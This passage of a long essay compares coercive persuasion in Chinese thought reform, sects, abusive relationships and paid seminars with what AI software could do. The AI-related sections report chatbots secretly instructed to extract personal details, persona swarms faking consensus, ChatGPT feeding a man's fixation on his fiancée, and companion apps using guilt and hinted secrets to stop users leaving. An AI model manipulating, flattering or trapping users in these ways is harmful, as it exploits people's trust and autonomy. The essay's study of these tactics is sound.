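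His reaction was unusual, as were those of Lifton's other Chinese interviewees, most of whom had rejected reform. Twelve of the fifteen had gone through it at an ordinary or a revolutionary university, and Lifton judged from their accounts of classmates that zealous converts and outright resisters were both minorities. He thought most Chinese intellectuals were "adapters", partly convinced and mainly concerned with finding a place in the new order. Even the conversions are hard to attribute to the groups, because many students had welcomed the Communist victory before they joined one.

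Kirkpatrick and Uliassi found that nearly all the soldiers conformed, though belief was much less common. Most of the men recited Marxist theory without discomfort because it meant little to them, but they hated having to accuse themselves. Those who disbelieved felt almost no guilt about lying and explained that they had had to. Fear also made them work harder and volunteer slogans sooner, and several who said they had never believed any of it had successful army careers. The sample was skewed at both ends. The most devoted soldiers may have died rather than surrender, and the army had probably already executed the most defiant or sent them to labor camps.

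### What came out in the Hundred Flowers campaign

Before the Hundred Flowers campaign, the Party believed it was winning intellectuals' support. Premier Chou En-lai cited a survey of 141 teachers at colleges in three cities, in which the share of "progressive" teachers had risen from 18 to 41 percent in six years. When the Party pressed intellectuals to speak freely in the spring of 1957, they attacked the reform program itself. One Peking professor called the term "thought reform" repulsive. A government official found the repeated re-education "disgusting" and thought it had embittered people it was supposed to win over. Students at Peking University covered a "Democratic Wall" with protests, although almost 90 percent of students belonged to the Communist Youth Corps.

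The Party cut off the criticism after about a month and turned on the critics, who recanted almost at once. Within weeks, students who had been among the loudest protesters had become the loudest in publicly denouncing "rightists".

The outburst is good evidence that reform had left much resentment, but it does not show that everyone had been pretending. Two students who had taken part told Lifton that most of their fellows still identified with the government. News from abroad had shaken them, including the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's speech denouncing Stalin, which someone had found in an American Communist newspaper in the library. Their disillusionment implies that they had once believed. Lifton warned that nobody could know what share of intellectuals agreed with the critics.

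Lifton proposed a "law of diminishing conversions", in which each new attempt to reform the same person adds more resentment than belief. Official estimates fit this. In 1958 Party commentators counted only a few intellectuals as fully reliable, down from Chou En-lai's estimate of 40 percent two years earlier, though they may have exaggerated the problem to spur people on. Drawing on fifteen years of reading Chinese statements, Lewis described the leaders as close to despair about the political training of the young.

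### North Korea's weekly sessions

North Korea has continued the practice for decades. From school age onward, most citizens attend regular "life review" sessions, usually weekly, in their school, workplace or neighborhood organization. A participant quotes one of the leaders, confesses to falling short of the quotation, and then criticizes someone else. In 2014, a United Nations commission of inquiry described these sessions as part of a system of indoctrination and surveillance. People who have left the country often say that friends agreed beforehand to accuse one another of harmless faults.

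In surveys of people who have left North Korea, Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, among others, found widespread discontent but little willingness to voice it. In several years of Seoul National University's surveys of recent arrivals, however, around half or more recalled feeling proud of Juche, the state's doctrine of self-reliance. People who leave are probably less loyal than those who stay, and they come disproportionately from the provinces bordering China. Almost everyone in North Korea attends criticism sessions, so there is no comparison group, and school, broadcasting and isolation could explain the pride equally well.

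### Can AI agents stand in for the group?

Software can collect an autobiography. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 people, in which chatbots secretly instructed to draw out personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots. The most effective approach offered sympathy and shared stories in return, and users saw little risk in it. Participants disclosed facts but did not judge themselves by a doctrine, and thought reform study groups wanted both.

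In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Tianqi Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether several AI agents influence people more than one does. Their 94 participants discussed social issues with one, three or five agents that all took the same side. The researchers kept the content the same, yet people who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further toward the agents' opinion. The study was small and short, and it had no matching group of humans, so it cannot show that agents sway opinion as much as people do.

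Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues had found contrary evidence in 2018, when they repeated Asch's test with small humanoid robots in place of his assistants. Adults yielded to human groups but not to the robots, while children aged seven to nine often copied the robots' wrong answers. Unlike today's agents, those robots could not argue.

The result may also depend on whether people know what they are talking to. Someone who mistakes twenty AI accounts in an online forum for people has the same reason to doubt himself as the students in Asch's experiments. A group of researchers warned in *Science* in 2026 that swarms of AI personas could fabricate a consensus in this way. Their warning is a forecast that relies on known psychology and assumes only that the accounts will be convincing.

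AI agents would apply group pressure more consistently than people, because none of them would ever break ranks by accident. But they can control only their own conversation, and a friend outside it could act like the ally in Asch's experiment, whose presence greatly reduced conformity. The Chinese groups were made up of people's classmates, comrades and neighbors, so members had hardly anyone else to ask.

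An AI group also lacks most of what made criticism painful. The soldiers talked about losing face in front of men they lived with, and expulsion from the Party could ruin a career. An AI agent's low opinion doesn't hurt a user unless he has come to care about it, and he can leave whenever he likes. Friendship is harder for AI agents to replace. In Peking, the cellmates' sincerity helped to win prisoners over. An AI agent can claim to have had a change of heart, but it has no past to give up and risks nothing by confessing.

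These gaps close if an institution with real power adds software to a human group. A government that already holds weekly sessions could use a program to compare each person's confessions over the years and identify friends who always accuse each other of minor faults. The threats and friendships would still come from people, but participants would lose one of their current ways of taking part insincerely.

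## How religious and political sects recruit and keep members

Unlike Chinese study groups, whose members had no real choice about attending, a sect in a democratic country has to recruit strangers who can refuse, and most do. In the 1970s researchers were able to study unusually closely how one such sect, the Unification Church, recruited its members. The Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954, and his followers believed he was the Messiah. His Western converts were mostly young, middle-class and well educated. Many gave up good career prospects to sell flowers in the street, and let Moon choose whom they would marry. Parents who could not understand this often concluded that the church had brainwashed their children.

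### From the street to the workshop

The Unification Church approached many people, but few became members. Members struck up conversations with young people in public places and invited them to a meal, a talk or a weekend away, without always mentioning the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon. Barker's *The Unification Church* (2018) describes a survey from the late 1970s in which just over a thousand Americans gave their opinions on 155 names. All but 3 percent had heard of Moon, and 1 percent admired him. The only person more of them said they did not admire was Charles Manson, whose followers had committed a series of murders. People who did not know the invitation came from Moon got to like their hosts before his reputation could put them off. Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist who studied the church, concluded from talking to members that deception had brought in about half of the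 new American recruits in the early 1970s.

The hosts then showered the guest with attention, usually called "love bombing". Eileen Barker, the British sociologist, experienced it during her research. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the church, quotes her account of being told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose and receiving a rose in San Francisco as "beautiful person of the weekend". The reviewer thought these were ordinary sales techniques taken further. Members also never left a guest alone, which kept guests from sharing their doubts with each other and finding an ally like the one in Asch's experiments.

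At one seven-day workshop in Barrytown, New York, several guests did find out, rebelled against the "buddy system" and demanded time to talk freely. One later wrote that when he insisted on leaving, his hosts never called the taxi they had promised, and his backpack then disappeared until he threatened to sue.

Such obstruction seems to have been rare. A psychiatric study that Robbins (2017) quotes found that 97 percent of the members interviewed had met with little more than disapproval when they thought of leaving. But those interviewed had stayed, so the study missed anyone who had to overcome obstruction to leave. Disapproval can also be effective after days of affection, because a guest who has become fond of his hosts has a reason not to disappoint them, and agreeing is the easiest way to please them.

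The workshops consisted mainly of lectures on Moon's teaching, with singing, games and discussion in between. At Camp K in northern California, members asked guests to recount their dreams each morning before breakfast, then interpreted the dreams for them. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes a weekend she spent there under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but she was struck by how strongly the members' subtle methods affected her.

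Guests also learned a vocabulary, an example of what Lifton called "loading the language". A member's immediate superior was his "Abel figure", so anyone who resisted an instruction was taking the part of Cain. Members attributed setbacks to Satan, and several warned Barker during her research that "Satan invades". A person who has learned these words sees a doubt as a sign that something is wrong with him almost as soon as he puts it to himself.

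Finally, each stage asked for only a little more than the last. A dinner led to a weekend, the weekend to a week, and the week to another twelve days. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had found a similar effect in 1966, when they asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign on their lawns. About 17 percent of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments have generally found smaller effects, and joining a new religion is a much larger commitment than displaying a lawn sign. In the workshops, though, dropouts strengthened the effect. People with strong doubts left at every step, so those who remained increasingly agreed with one another without anyone having to silence dissenters.

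### A thousand guests

Barker began her study after a member of the church asked if she would like to do one. She spent two years negotiating terms and insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members. She drew a random sample from the list for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and to a control group of young people outside the church. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls tracking more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

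Galanter followed 104 guests through a 21-day sequence of workshops in the United States and tested them at several points. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that 71 percent dropped out after the first two days and 9 percent eventually joined.

| Stage | London area | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attend the first weekend | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go on to the seven-day workshop | not given | 288 |
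| Go on to the twelve-day workshop | not given | 173 |
| Join | 100 | 87 |
| Still members | 40 after two years | 58 after six months |

The last American figure represents only six people, so the table is rough. Even so, two researchers in different countries, using different methods, found nearly the same rate of joining.

Many more people dropped out before the workshops. A reviewer quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* calculated from Barker's counts that fewer than one in two hundred visitors to a center were still in the movement two years later. At that rate, if 40 of a thousand workshop guests remained, more than 8,000 people must have visited a center.

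This rate of loss explains why the church was so much smaller than it looked. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners complained to the station. One of them, the chairman of an anti-cult group, said he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, since most people who joined soon left. Some critics accused Barker of being a Moonie or a dupe of the church, and other sociologists criticized colleagues who, like her, accepted invitations to its conferences. But her count made the church look ineffective at recruiting, while its own publicity claimed huge numbers.

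### Strong influence on a few, or self-selection

The workshops were not irresistible, since only forty of a thousand guests became members. Forty is still a large number considering what the church asked of them, but it doesn't show whether the workshops changed those people or only identified people who were already inclined to join.

Galanter's tests support selection both early and late in the sequence. Guests who stayed after the first weekend liked the group more and accepted more of its creed than those who went home. Among those who stayed longer, outside ties mattered more than conviction. The people who joined and those who dropped out late were equally attached to the group and equally convinced of its teaching, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it.

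The workshops may still have had an effect, because everyone who reached the later stages had come to accept much of a doctrine that most of them had never heard of a month before. Some of the early enthusiasm may have been a response to the welcome. Barker believed that members joined neither under total external control nor by completely free choice. She thought the movement offered young people something they felt, "or could be easily led to feel", was missing from their lives. Her review of the research, *Religious Movements* (1986), reports that she and others found little evidence that converts were unusually weak or disturbed.

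To separate the two effects, someone would have had to turn away half of the applicants at random and track them. If 25 of every thousand people turned away had joined another all-consuming group within two years, the workshops would have redirected 25 people and created 15 new commitments. If only five had done so, the workshops would have created 35. Either way, the church would have had the same forty members, who would probably have told the same stories of conversion.

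Unlike recruits, the children of members had not chosen to join, and the church had taught them its beliefs from birth. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort born into the movement later left it. This is hard to reconcile with the church having a lasting power to instill belief, even under conditions far more favorable than a weekend retreat.

### What leaving costs

Zablocki, the Rutgers sociologist who defended the concept of brainwashing, accepted that recruitment rates were low but thought them irrelevant to whether brainwashing occurs. *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) treats brainwashing as one of several things that make it hard to leave a religious community. On this account it happens to people who have already converted, so the departure of 960 of the thousand guests is not evidence for or against it. Testing for it would mean finding out whether the remaining forty could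 leave if they wanted to.

Some of the obstacles to leaving are easy to see. CREST's *How beliefs may come and go*, a guide from a British center for security research, points to the spouse, children and home that a member may have acquired in the group, and to the friends and relatives he has cut off. Full-time Unificationists had usually also interrupted a career and gone without a salary of their own. Moon could decide where they lived, what work they did and when they consummated their marriages. Because the doctrine held that couples would be reunited in the spirit world, leaving might mean giving up a marriage for eternity.

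Donations add to the cost, because a person who has given away his savings has less to live on and a strong reason to believe the money was well spent. Barker cites a website for disillusioned former members which claims that Japanese followers were told to buy houses in the spirit world for 1.6 million yen each, before the ones nearest to God sold out. (Japanese courts have since ordered the church's dissolution there.)

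Political groups can make similar demands without promising an afterlife. The Democratic Workers Party, a small Marxist-Leninist organization in California, gave its members new names, filled their days with party work and took most of their income. Janja Lalich, who later wrote about cults with Singer, belonged to it for about ten years. In 1985, while the party's leader, Marlene Dixon, was abroad, members began to talk openly about her, and they soon voted to expel her and dissolve the party. The group had apparently held together largely because members didn't know what the others thought.

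Zablocki was more interested in psychological barriers to leaving, such as terror at the thought of life outside the group. He expected groups to cultivate these because watching people is expensive. He called the resulting member a "deployable agent", someone who will carry out orders he would once have found repugnant. Unlike Asch's participants, who conformed in front of an audience, or the Korean prisoners, who complied under guard, a deployable agent obeys even when nobody is watching.

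The psychologist Dick Anthony wrote a 103-page critique of Zablocki's theory of brainwashing. He objected, among other things, that feeling trapped is hard to measure, and that Zablocki had not shown that totalist groups are any harder to leave than other demanding ones. Zablocki (2005) divided the critique into 98 propositions and concluded that none of them damaged his theory, though a neutral reader could disagree. He answered the measurement objection better, pointing out that psychologists already use questionnaires to measure hidden states such as dogmatism and could do the same for feeling trapped. But he was arguing only that his theory could be tested, and said he was not trying to show that brainwashing happens.

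Exit costs cannot have been very high for most Unificationists, since most left within two years. Zablocki could answer that these people had not yet gone through the process he describes. That answer works only if researchers can identify who has gone through it without looking at who stayed. Otherwise, no evidence about people who leave could count against his theory.

### Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo

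A few groups have gone much further. Jim Jones, an ordained Protestant minister, founded the Peoples Temple in Indiana in the 1950s and later moved it to California. Its racial integration and social services attracted thousands of people there, many of them Black and poor. In 1977 most of the committed members followed him to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. On November 18, 1978, gunmen from the Temple killed Leo Ryan, a US congressman who had come to investigate, and four others. A few hours later, Jones and more than 900 followers were dead, most of them from cyanide.

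According to Barker, the Jonestown community had rehearsed the suicide several times, and the killing began with the babies. Nearly 300 of the dead, almost a third, were under 17 and cannot be counted as people Jones persuaded. Barker also wrote in 1986 that several members had been shot while trying to escape into the jungle, but investigators attributed only two deaths in the settlement to gunfire, those of Jones and one of his nurses. Survivors did describe armed guards around the meeting. In an audio recording of the meeting, a member, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down.

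In California, people who disliked what the Peoples Temple was becoming could leave, and some did, so those who went to Guyana had already passed through years of selection. There Jim Jones held their passports, the Temple had their money, and he read them his own version of the news over loudspeakers. Rehearsals of the mass suicide then got them used to the idea, just as a weekend workshop led recruits to a week-long one. Isolation removed every outside check at once, and the threat of force dealt with those who were still unwilling. Neither isolation nor force is enough to explain the adults who drank the poison willingly, and it's impossible to know how many there were.

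Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement that Shoko Asahara built up from a yoga class in the 1980s, had around 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. More than a thousand of them were "renunciants" who had given it their property, cut off their families and moved into its compounds. A much smaller number made nerve gas. In March 1995 Asahara's followers, including an experienced heart surgeon, released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

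Violence began early in Aum Shinrikyo and made leaving more dangerous. In 1989 Asahara's lieutenants killed a member who wanted to leave and knew that the group had concealed an accidental death. Later that year they murdered a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Everyone involved now faced prison or execution if the group collapsed. Asahara called such killings *poa*, a Buddhist term for transferring consciousness at death, and taught that they sent the victim to a better rebirth. Leaders also gave followers LSD during initiations and locked up some who tried to leave. Most ordinary members knew nothing of the murders, so the extreme obedience was limited to a few dozen people whom Asahara had picked from among his most devoted followers and then bound to him by shared guilt.

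### What software could take over

Software can handle the first stage of recruitment cheaply. A chatbot can start conversations with any number of strangers, keep a record of what each one lacks, and compliment them indefinitely. It could also look for people with few close ties, the trait that distinguished Galanter's joiners. If the London proportions held, a sect that reached a hundred times as many people would need about 100,000 workshop places to gain 4,000 lasting members. The proportions would probably get worse, because people who answer a message lack the curiosity that leads others to walk into a religious center.

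Extremist groups are known to use AI mostly at this first stage. In 2024, for example, supporters of the Islamic State circulated propaganda bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders. Such videos may reach more people, but they do not give viewers a friend in the group. Some heavy chatbot users have formed spiritual beliefs about AI itself, and most seem to have done so without a recruiter.

People can become attached to software. When the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described their reaction as grief. But the church's affection had two features that ordinary chatbots lack. First, it depended on agreement, whereas chatbots tend to flatter users whatever they believe, a tendency called sycophancy. A sect could change this by instructing its chatbot to grow warmer as the user came closer to the doctrine. Second, the affection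 came from people the recruit could live with, work beside and marry, which would be harder to reproduce with a chatbot. Those ties brought him into the house and later made leaving painful. Leaving a chatbot is much easier, unless the user has also given the group money or secrets, or it has replaced his old friends.

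## Isolation and monitoring in abusive relationships

An abusive partner can hold someone as firmly as a sect does, without a doctrine or a group of believers. He may never hit her, but he quarrels with her friends until they stop visiting, takes charge of her wages, checks her phone, and makes rules about how she dresses and cooks. When she objects, he tells her she is imagining things. In the 1980s, advocates for battered women noticed that Biderman's list of the methods interrogators used in Korea matched much of what their clients described, including petty rules and occasional kindness. This pattern is now usually called coercive control. Men suffer it too, though most people who seek help are women.

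### Stark's account

Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped to found one of the first shelters for battered women, gave the idea its best-known form in *Coercive Control* (2007). The book uses court records and interviews to describe men who made their partners keep logs of what they ate, or play "beeper games" in which a woman had to answer her pager at once. Stark distinguished coercion from control, though the two usually occur together. CREVAWC (2022), a Canadian research center on violence against women, takes its definitions from his book. Coercion means using force or threats to change what someone does, while control means getting obedience indirectly, by monopolizing what the partner needs, regulating the details of her day and removing the support she would need to judge for herself.

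Each of these tactics makes it harder for the victim to leave. Without friends, she has nowhere to stay and nobody to tell her that his behavior isn't normal. Without money, she can't rent a room. If he reads her messages, he will learn of her plans. There are so many petty rules that she is always breaking one, and she spends her attention guessing what he wants.

Stark called coercive control a crime against liberty rather than a form of assault, and several countries have since made it a criminal offense. Police had been looking at one incident at a time, and most incidents seemed minor on their own. Stark and Hester's 2019 review *Coercive Control* cites research from Northumberland in northern England, where a man's fiftieth offense was no more likely than his first to bring a criminal penalty.

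### Johnson's types of partner violence

Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about surveys in which women reported hitting their partners about as often as men did. Shelter workers could not reconcile this with what they saw. Michael Johnson, an American sociologist, argued in 1995 that the two sides were studying different kinds of violence. In "situational couple violence", an argument escalates into violence. In what he later called "intimate terrorism", one partner uses violence as part of a general effort to control the other. He also named two less common types: violent resistance, in which a victim fights back, and mutual violent control, in which both partners want to dominate.

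According to CREVAWC, which cites Johnson, situational violence occurs in 12 to 18 percent of heterosexual relationships and intimate terrorism in 2 to 4 percent. Men and women are equally likely to use situational violence, but men are more likely to use intimate terrorism.

Johnson reanalyzed interviews from the 1970s with women in the Pittsburgh area. Intimate terrorists made up 11 percent of the violent husbands in the general sample, 68 percent of those whose wives had gone to court, and 79 percent of those whose wives had gone to a shelter. Each side in the dispute had described its own sample correctly.

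All of Johnson's types involve physical violence, so his 2 to 4 percent leaves out the partner who controls without hitting.

### Measuring a pattern

Most studies use questionnaires that ask how often a partner did certain things. A common one, the Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory, scores dominance and isolation separately from insults and shouting. Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2023), in *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, point out that a researcher can't tell from an answer like "he threatened me" whether the threat was part of a heated quarrel or of years of domination.

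Estimates of coercive control therefore vary widely. Surveys that count any controlling act find that about four in ten women, and as many men, have experienced one. Lohmann and colleagues report coercive control in up to 58 percent of relationships with partner abuse. A review by AIFS, the Australian government's institute for family research, found that some studies had no measure of coercive control and used the term for emotional abuse. In 2017 the statisticians running the Crime Survey for England and Wales tried nine new questions about controlling behavior on half their sample, and these identified considerably fewer victims than the old questions did. Nobody could tell whether the new questions missed victims or the old ones counted people who were not victims.

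Some critics conclude that the concept of coercive control is too broad to be useful. The British sociologists Sylvia Walby and Jude Towers regard all physical violence between partners as controlling, and would measure abuse by counting assaults and grading their seriousness. Their approach exposed an error in official figures, which capped the number of crimes counted per victim. When Walby's team removed the cap, they found that violent crime against women had been rising since 2009. Other critics fear that police will neglect ordinary assaults, or that abusive men will claim that their partners control them. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* (2012) reports that laws against "psychological violence" have already led to the arrest of victims, but it recommends replacing that term with "coercive control", which it considers narrower.

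Stark and Hester reply that coercive control differs from psychological abuse because it usually includes violence. They also concede that lawmaking has moved much faster than the research. The critics have the stronger argument about measurement, but a count of assaults would miss women like the separated mother who told the researcher Kimberly Crossman that her husband "could scare me without laying a hand on me". It would also miss many cases known to the police. In data from Merseyside in northwest England, cited in Women's Aid's *What is coercive control?*, only 63 percent of coercive control cases included reports of physical violence.

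### Harm with and without violence

Lohmann and colleagues combined 45 studies and found that coercive control had a correlation of 0.32 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.27 with depression. The first figure means that coercive control statistically explains about a tenth of the variation in PTSD symptoms. They had expected coercive control to do more harm than psychological abuse in general, but the correlations for psychological abuse were similar, at 0.34 for PTSD and 0.33 for depression. Earlier reviews of physical violence had found correlations of 0.34 for PTSD and between 0.25 and 0.35 for depression.

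In these figures, control is about as closely linked to trauma as physical violence is. They don't prove that control causes trauma by itself, because many of the women had suffered both and the analysis used symptoms measured at a single point in time. Studies that follow women whose partners controlled them but never hit them would give a better comparison, but they are few and small.

Control is also linked to homicide. Jacquelyn Campbell, an American professor of nursing, led a study comparing 220 women killed by partners or former partners with 343 abused women who were still alive. Women who had a highly controlling partner and had separated from him after living together had about nine times the odds of being killed. Relatives and friends answered for the dead women, and may have remembered more control because they knew the women had been killed. In Britain, Jane Monckton Smith and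 colleagues found controlling behavior in 92 percent of 358 killings of women by men, but this figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group of women who survived. Killing is rare even among controlling men, so these findings are more useful for recognizing when a woman is in most danger than for predicting which men will kill.

### What the victim comes to believe

Fear explains much of what victims do, without any need to assume that their beliefs have changed. The National Domestic and Family Violence Bench Book, a reference for Australian judges, summarizes research in which many women feared that leaving would provoke retaliation, and some did suffer worse abuse when they tried. Stark and Hester quote a British study in which more than 90 percent of women who had left were abused afterwards. A woman who stays because she thinks her partner will come after her may be right. The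 psychiatrist Judith Herman, quoted in BCSTH's *Coercive Control* (2022), observes that outsiders tend to assume they would have shown more courage.

Other beliefs do seem to change, mostly the victim's beliefs about herself. In surveys from many countries, women describe "gas-light games" that made them feel crazy. The term comes from a play and film in which a husband convinces his wife that she is imagining things. In most homes only two people see what happens, so if he denies it, she has only her memory to rely on. A friend who had been there could settle it, but by then she is often cut off from her friends.

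The World Health Organization recognizes a "complex" form of PTSD that typically follows long ordeals with no escape. Its symptoms include a lasting sense of being worthless, so measuring it would be a natural way to test whether coercive control changes how people see themselves. Lohmann and colleagues found only one study of coercive control that had measured it.

Attachment to the abuser can also outlast the relationship. In 1993 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter reported on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Those whose partners had alternated most sharply between cruelty and kindness tended to remain more attached, which fits Farber and colleagues' point about unpredictable relief in the Korean camps. Six months later, the women's attachment had fallen by about a quarter. The women described their partners' behavior from memory, and those who were still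 attached may have remembered more of the kindness.

Researchers have paid much less attention to whether victims adopt the abuser's values, such as whether they come to agree that a wife should obey. It's also hard to test whether such changes survive release, because the abuse so often continues after the woman has left. The evidence supports the narrower claims that victims obey out of fear, which is often justified, and that some lose confidence in their own judgment.

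### Technology in the abuser's hands

Monitoring a partner used to take time, since the abuser had to follow her, phone home or question the children. A phone now does most of this automatically. Merseyside's cases included phone trackers and control of the victim's social media, and AIFS lists text messages, GPS and online monitoring among the usual means. Most of this monitoring requires no technical skill, because couples often share passwords and phone plans, and an abuser can demand to see the screen.

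*AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, Dupré's investigation for the technology news site Futurism, identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot, usually OpenAI's ChatGPT, fed a user's fixation on another person. One woman's fiancé turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" when the couple began having problems in mid-2024. He was soon spending hours a day telling it what she had said and done, then sending her screenshots in which it diagnosed her with personality disorders and accused her of hiding her true feelings in coded language. He would ask her why it said these things if they weren't true. As far as she knew, he had never been abusive before, but he began to push her to the ground and once punched her. After they separated, he posted intimate images of her and the names of her children.

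The fiancé apparently took the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion, although it was based only on his side of the story. For her, the chatbot became a second source of accusations at home. Alan Underwood, a psychologist at Britain's National Stalking Clinic, told Dupré that chatbots offer an outlet with very little risk of rejection or challenge, and that they return a user's ideas "amped up".

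The investigation can't show how often this happens, or whether the man would have become violent anyway. Delusions can begin in people with no known history, and abuse often occurs in troubled relationships. OpenAI did not respond to Dupré's questions. Screenshots of conversations provide somewhat firmer evidence that ChatGPT encouraged Brett Dadig, a Pennsylvania podcaster whom US prosecutors indicted in 2025 for stalking at least 11 women. Chatbots can also help a stalker find someone. Futurism reported that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok often gave out the correct home addresses of private individuals, along with details nobody had asked for.

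### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Many earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what such apps do when a user tries to leave. They first measured how often users say goodbye to a chatbot, and found that users did so in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones.

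For the main audit, they had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. They judged 59 percent of the replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. They judged none manipulative for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31 percent.

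They then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and sent it a farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit, and participants could leave or go on chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply there was a plainer one.)

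| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to tell (fear of missing out) | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

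Every tactic kept people longer, but the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that people stayed out of enjoyment or guilt. Three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. One answered the chatbot's pleading with "You have been more than enough."

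The hint at a secret, in the second row, kept people in the conversation longest and made them no more likely to quit. A company that kept whichever replies lengthened conversations would therefore probably end up using it, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote such lines into the apps or the models picked them up in training.

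The participants were strangers to Jessie, and a third experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for five minutes and those who had chatted for fifteen. Guilt might work much better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year, but the experiments didn't test this. They measured minutes and messages, so they give no reason to think anyone's beliefs or values changed.

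### Where the abuser is still needed

Software can monitor someone better than a jealous husband can because it can run continuously. A language model could read a year of a woman's messages and list everyone she has complained to. Tailoring messages to the victim helps an abusive partner less than it would help a stranger, because the partner already knows what she is ashamed of and which friend she would call. In the experiments with Jessie, the same few lines worked on people the chatbot knew very little about.

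The rest of coercive control depends on a person with a hold over the victim's life. A companion app can send messages begging a user to stay, but it can't take her wages, put her out of the house, threaten to keep her children or wait for her outside work. She may spend evenings on it that she used to spend with friends, but it can't forbid her to see them. Companion apps exceed an abuser only in reach. A controlling man dominates one household, while the apps have hundreds of millions of users, so even weak pressure to stay when users try to leave adds up to a great deal of time.

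A woman whose partner has driven away her friends has good reason to confide in a chatbot. But if he has her password, he can read everything she has told it, including any plans to leave.

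## Paid seminars and multilevel marketing

Large-group awareness trainings are paid seminars, usually held over several long days, that promise personal transformation through intense group exercises. Multilevel marketing companies sell through participants who also earn from the purchases or sales of the people they recruit. A woman may have good reason to fear leaving a controlling partner, but neither of these businesses confines its customers. They therefore give some idea of how exhaustion, public confession and being surrounded by enthusiastic people can affect those who are free to leave.

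### The seminar weekend

The best-known training was est, short for Erhard Seminars Training, which the former salesman Werner Erhard founded in San Francisco in 1971. Up to 250 people at a time attended for about 60 hours. They agreed beforehand not to talk to one another and to use the toilet only during announced breaks. In 1985 Erhard replaced est with a milder course, the Forum, which survives as the Landmark Forum. A rival, Lifespring, claimed to have trained over 400,000 people before it closed in the mid-1990s amid lawsuits, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *LIFESPRING TIMELINE*.

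The courses differ but tend to follow the same order. The leader explains that people suffer less from their circumstances than from how they interpret them. Rubinstein (2005) points out in *Characteristics of participants in the Forum, psychotherapy clients, and control participants* that cognitive therapists share this idea. Participants then stand up and tell a room of strangers about a divorce or a parent's death. The leader challenges the story and presses the speaker to take responsibility for being unhappy. Trainers at est also swore at people. Many speakers cry, feel relieved and get applause, which shows everyone watching what kind of story is rewarded.

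Seminar companies ask participants, while they are still elated, to bring in more customers. Landmark does not advertise and relies on participants to recruit relatives and friends. In 2016 it had about 500 employees and 7,500 volunteers. Most seminar companies also urge graduates to sign up for further seminars.

Janice Haaken and Richard Adams took part in a Lifespring training as observers. In *Pathology as "Personal Growth"* (1983), they argued that the training made participants regress until their grip on reality was significantly impaired, but they did not claim that the effect lasted. Lifespring's leaders said they had no doctrine and called "beliefs" a primitive level of awareness, which made it hard for participants to argue with them.

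### Testimony and measured change

Jeffrey Fisher, the psychologist who told the APA in 1987 that the research on cults contained no good, hard data, was collecting data on the Forum at about that time. *Evaluating a Large Group Awareness Training* (1990), by Fisher, Silver and colleagues, compared 83 people who attended the Forum in 1985 with 52 similar people who did not. The researchers told both groups that the study was about quality of life. They measured self-esteem, social skills, health and life satisfaction, among other things, a few weeks before the course, a few weeks after it and again after 18 months.

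The only change was that, a few weeks after the course, participants felt slightly more in control of their lives, which is what the Forum teaches people to feel. Eighteen months later this gain had disappeared. Erhard's company paid for the study, but the contract left the methods to the researchers, and the result was not one a sponsor would have wanted.

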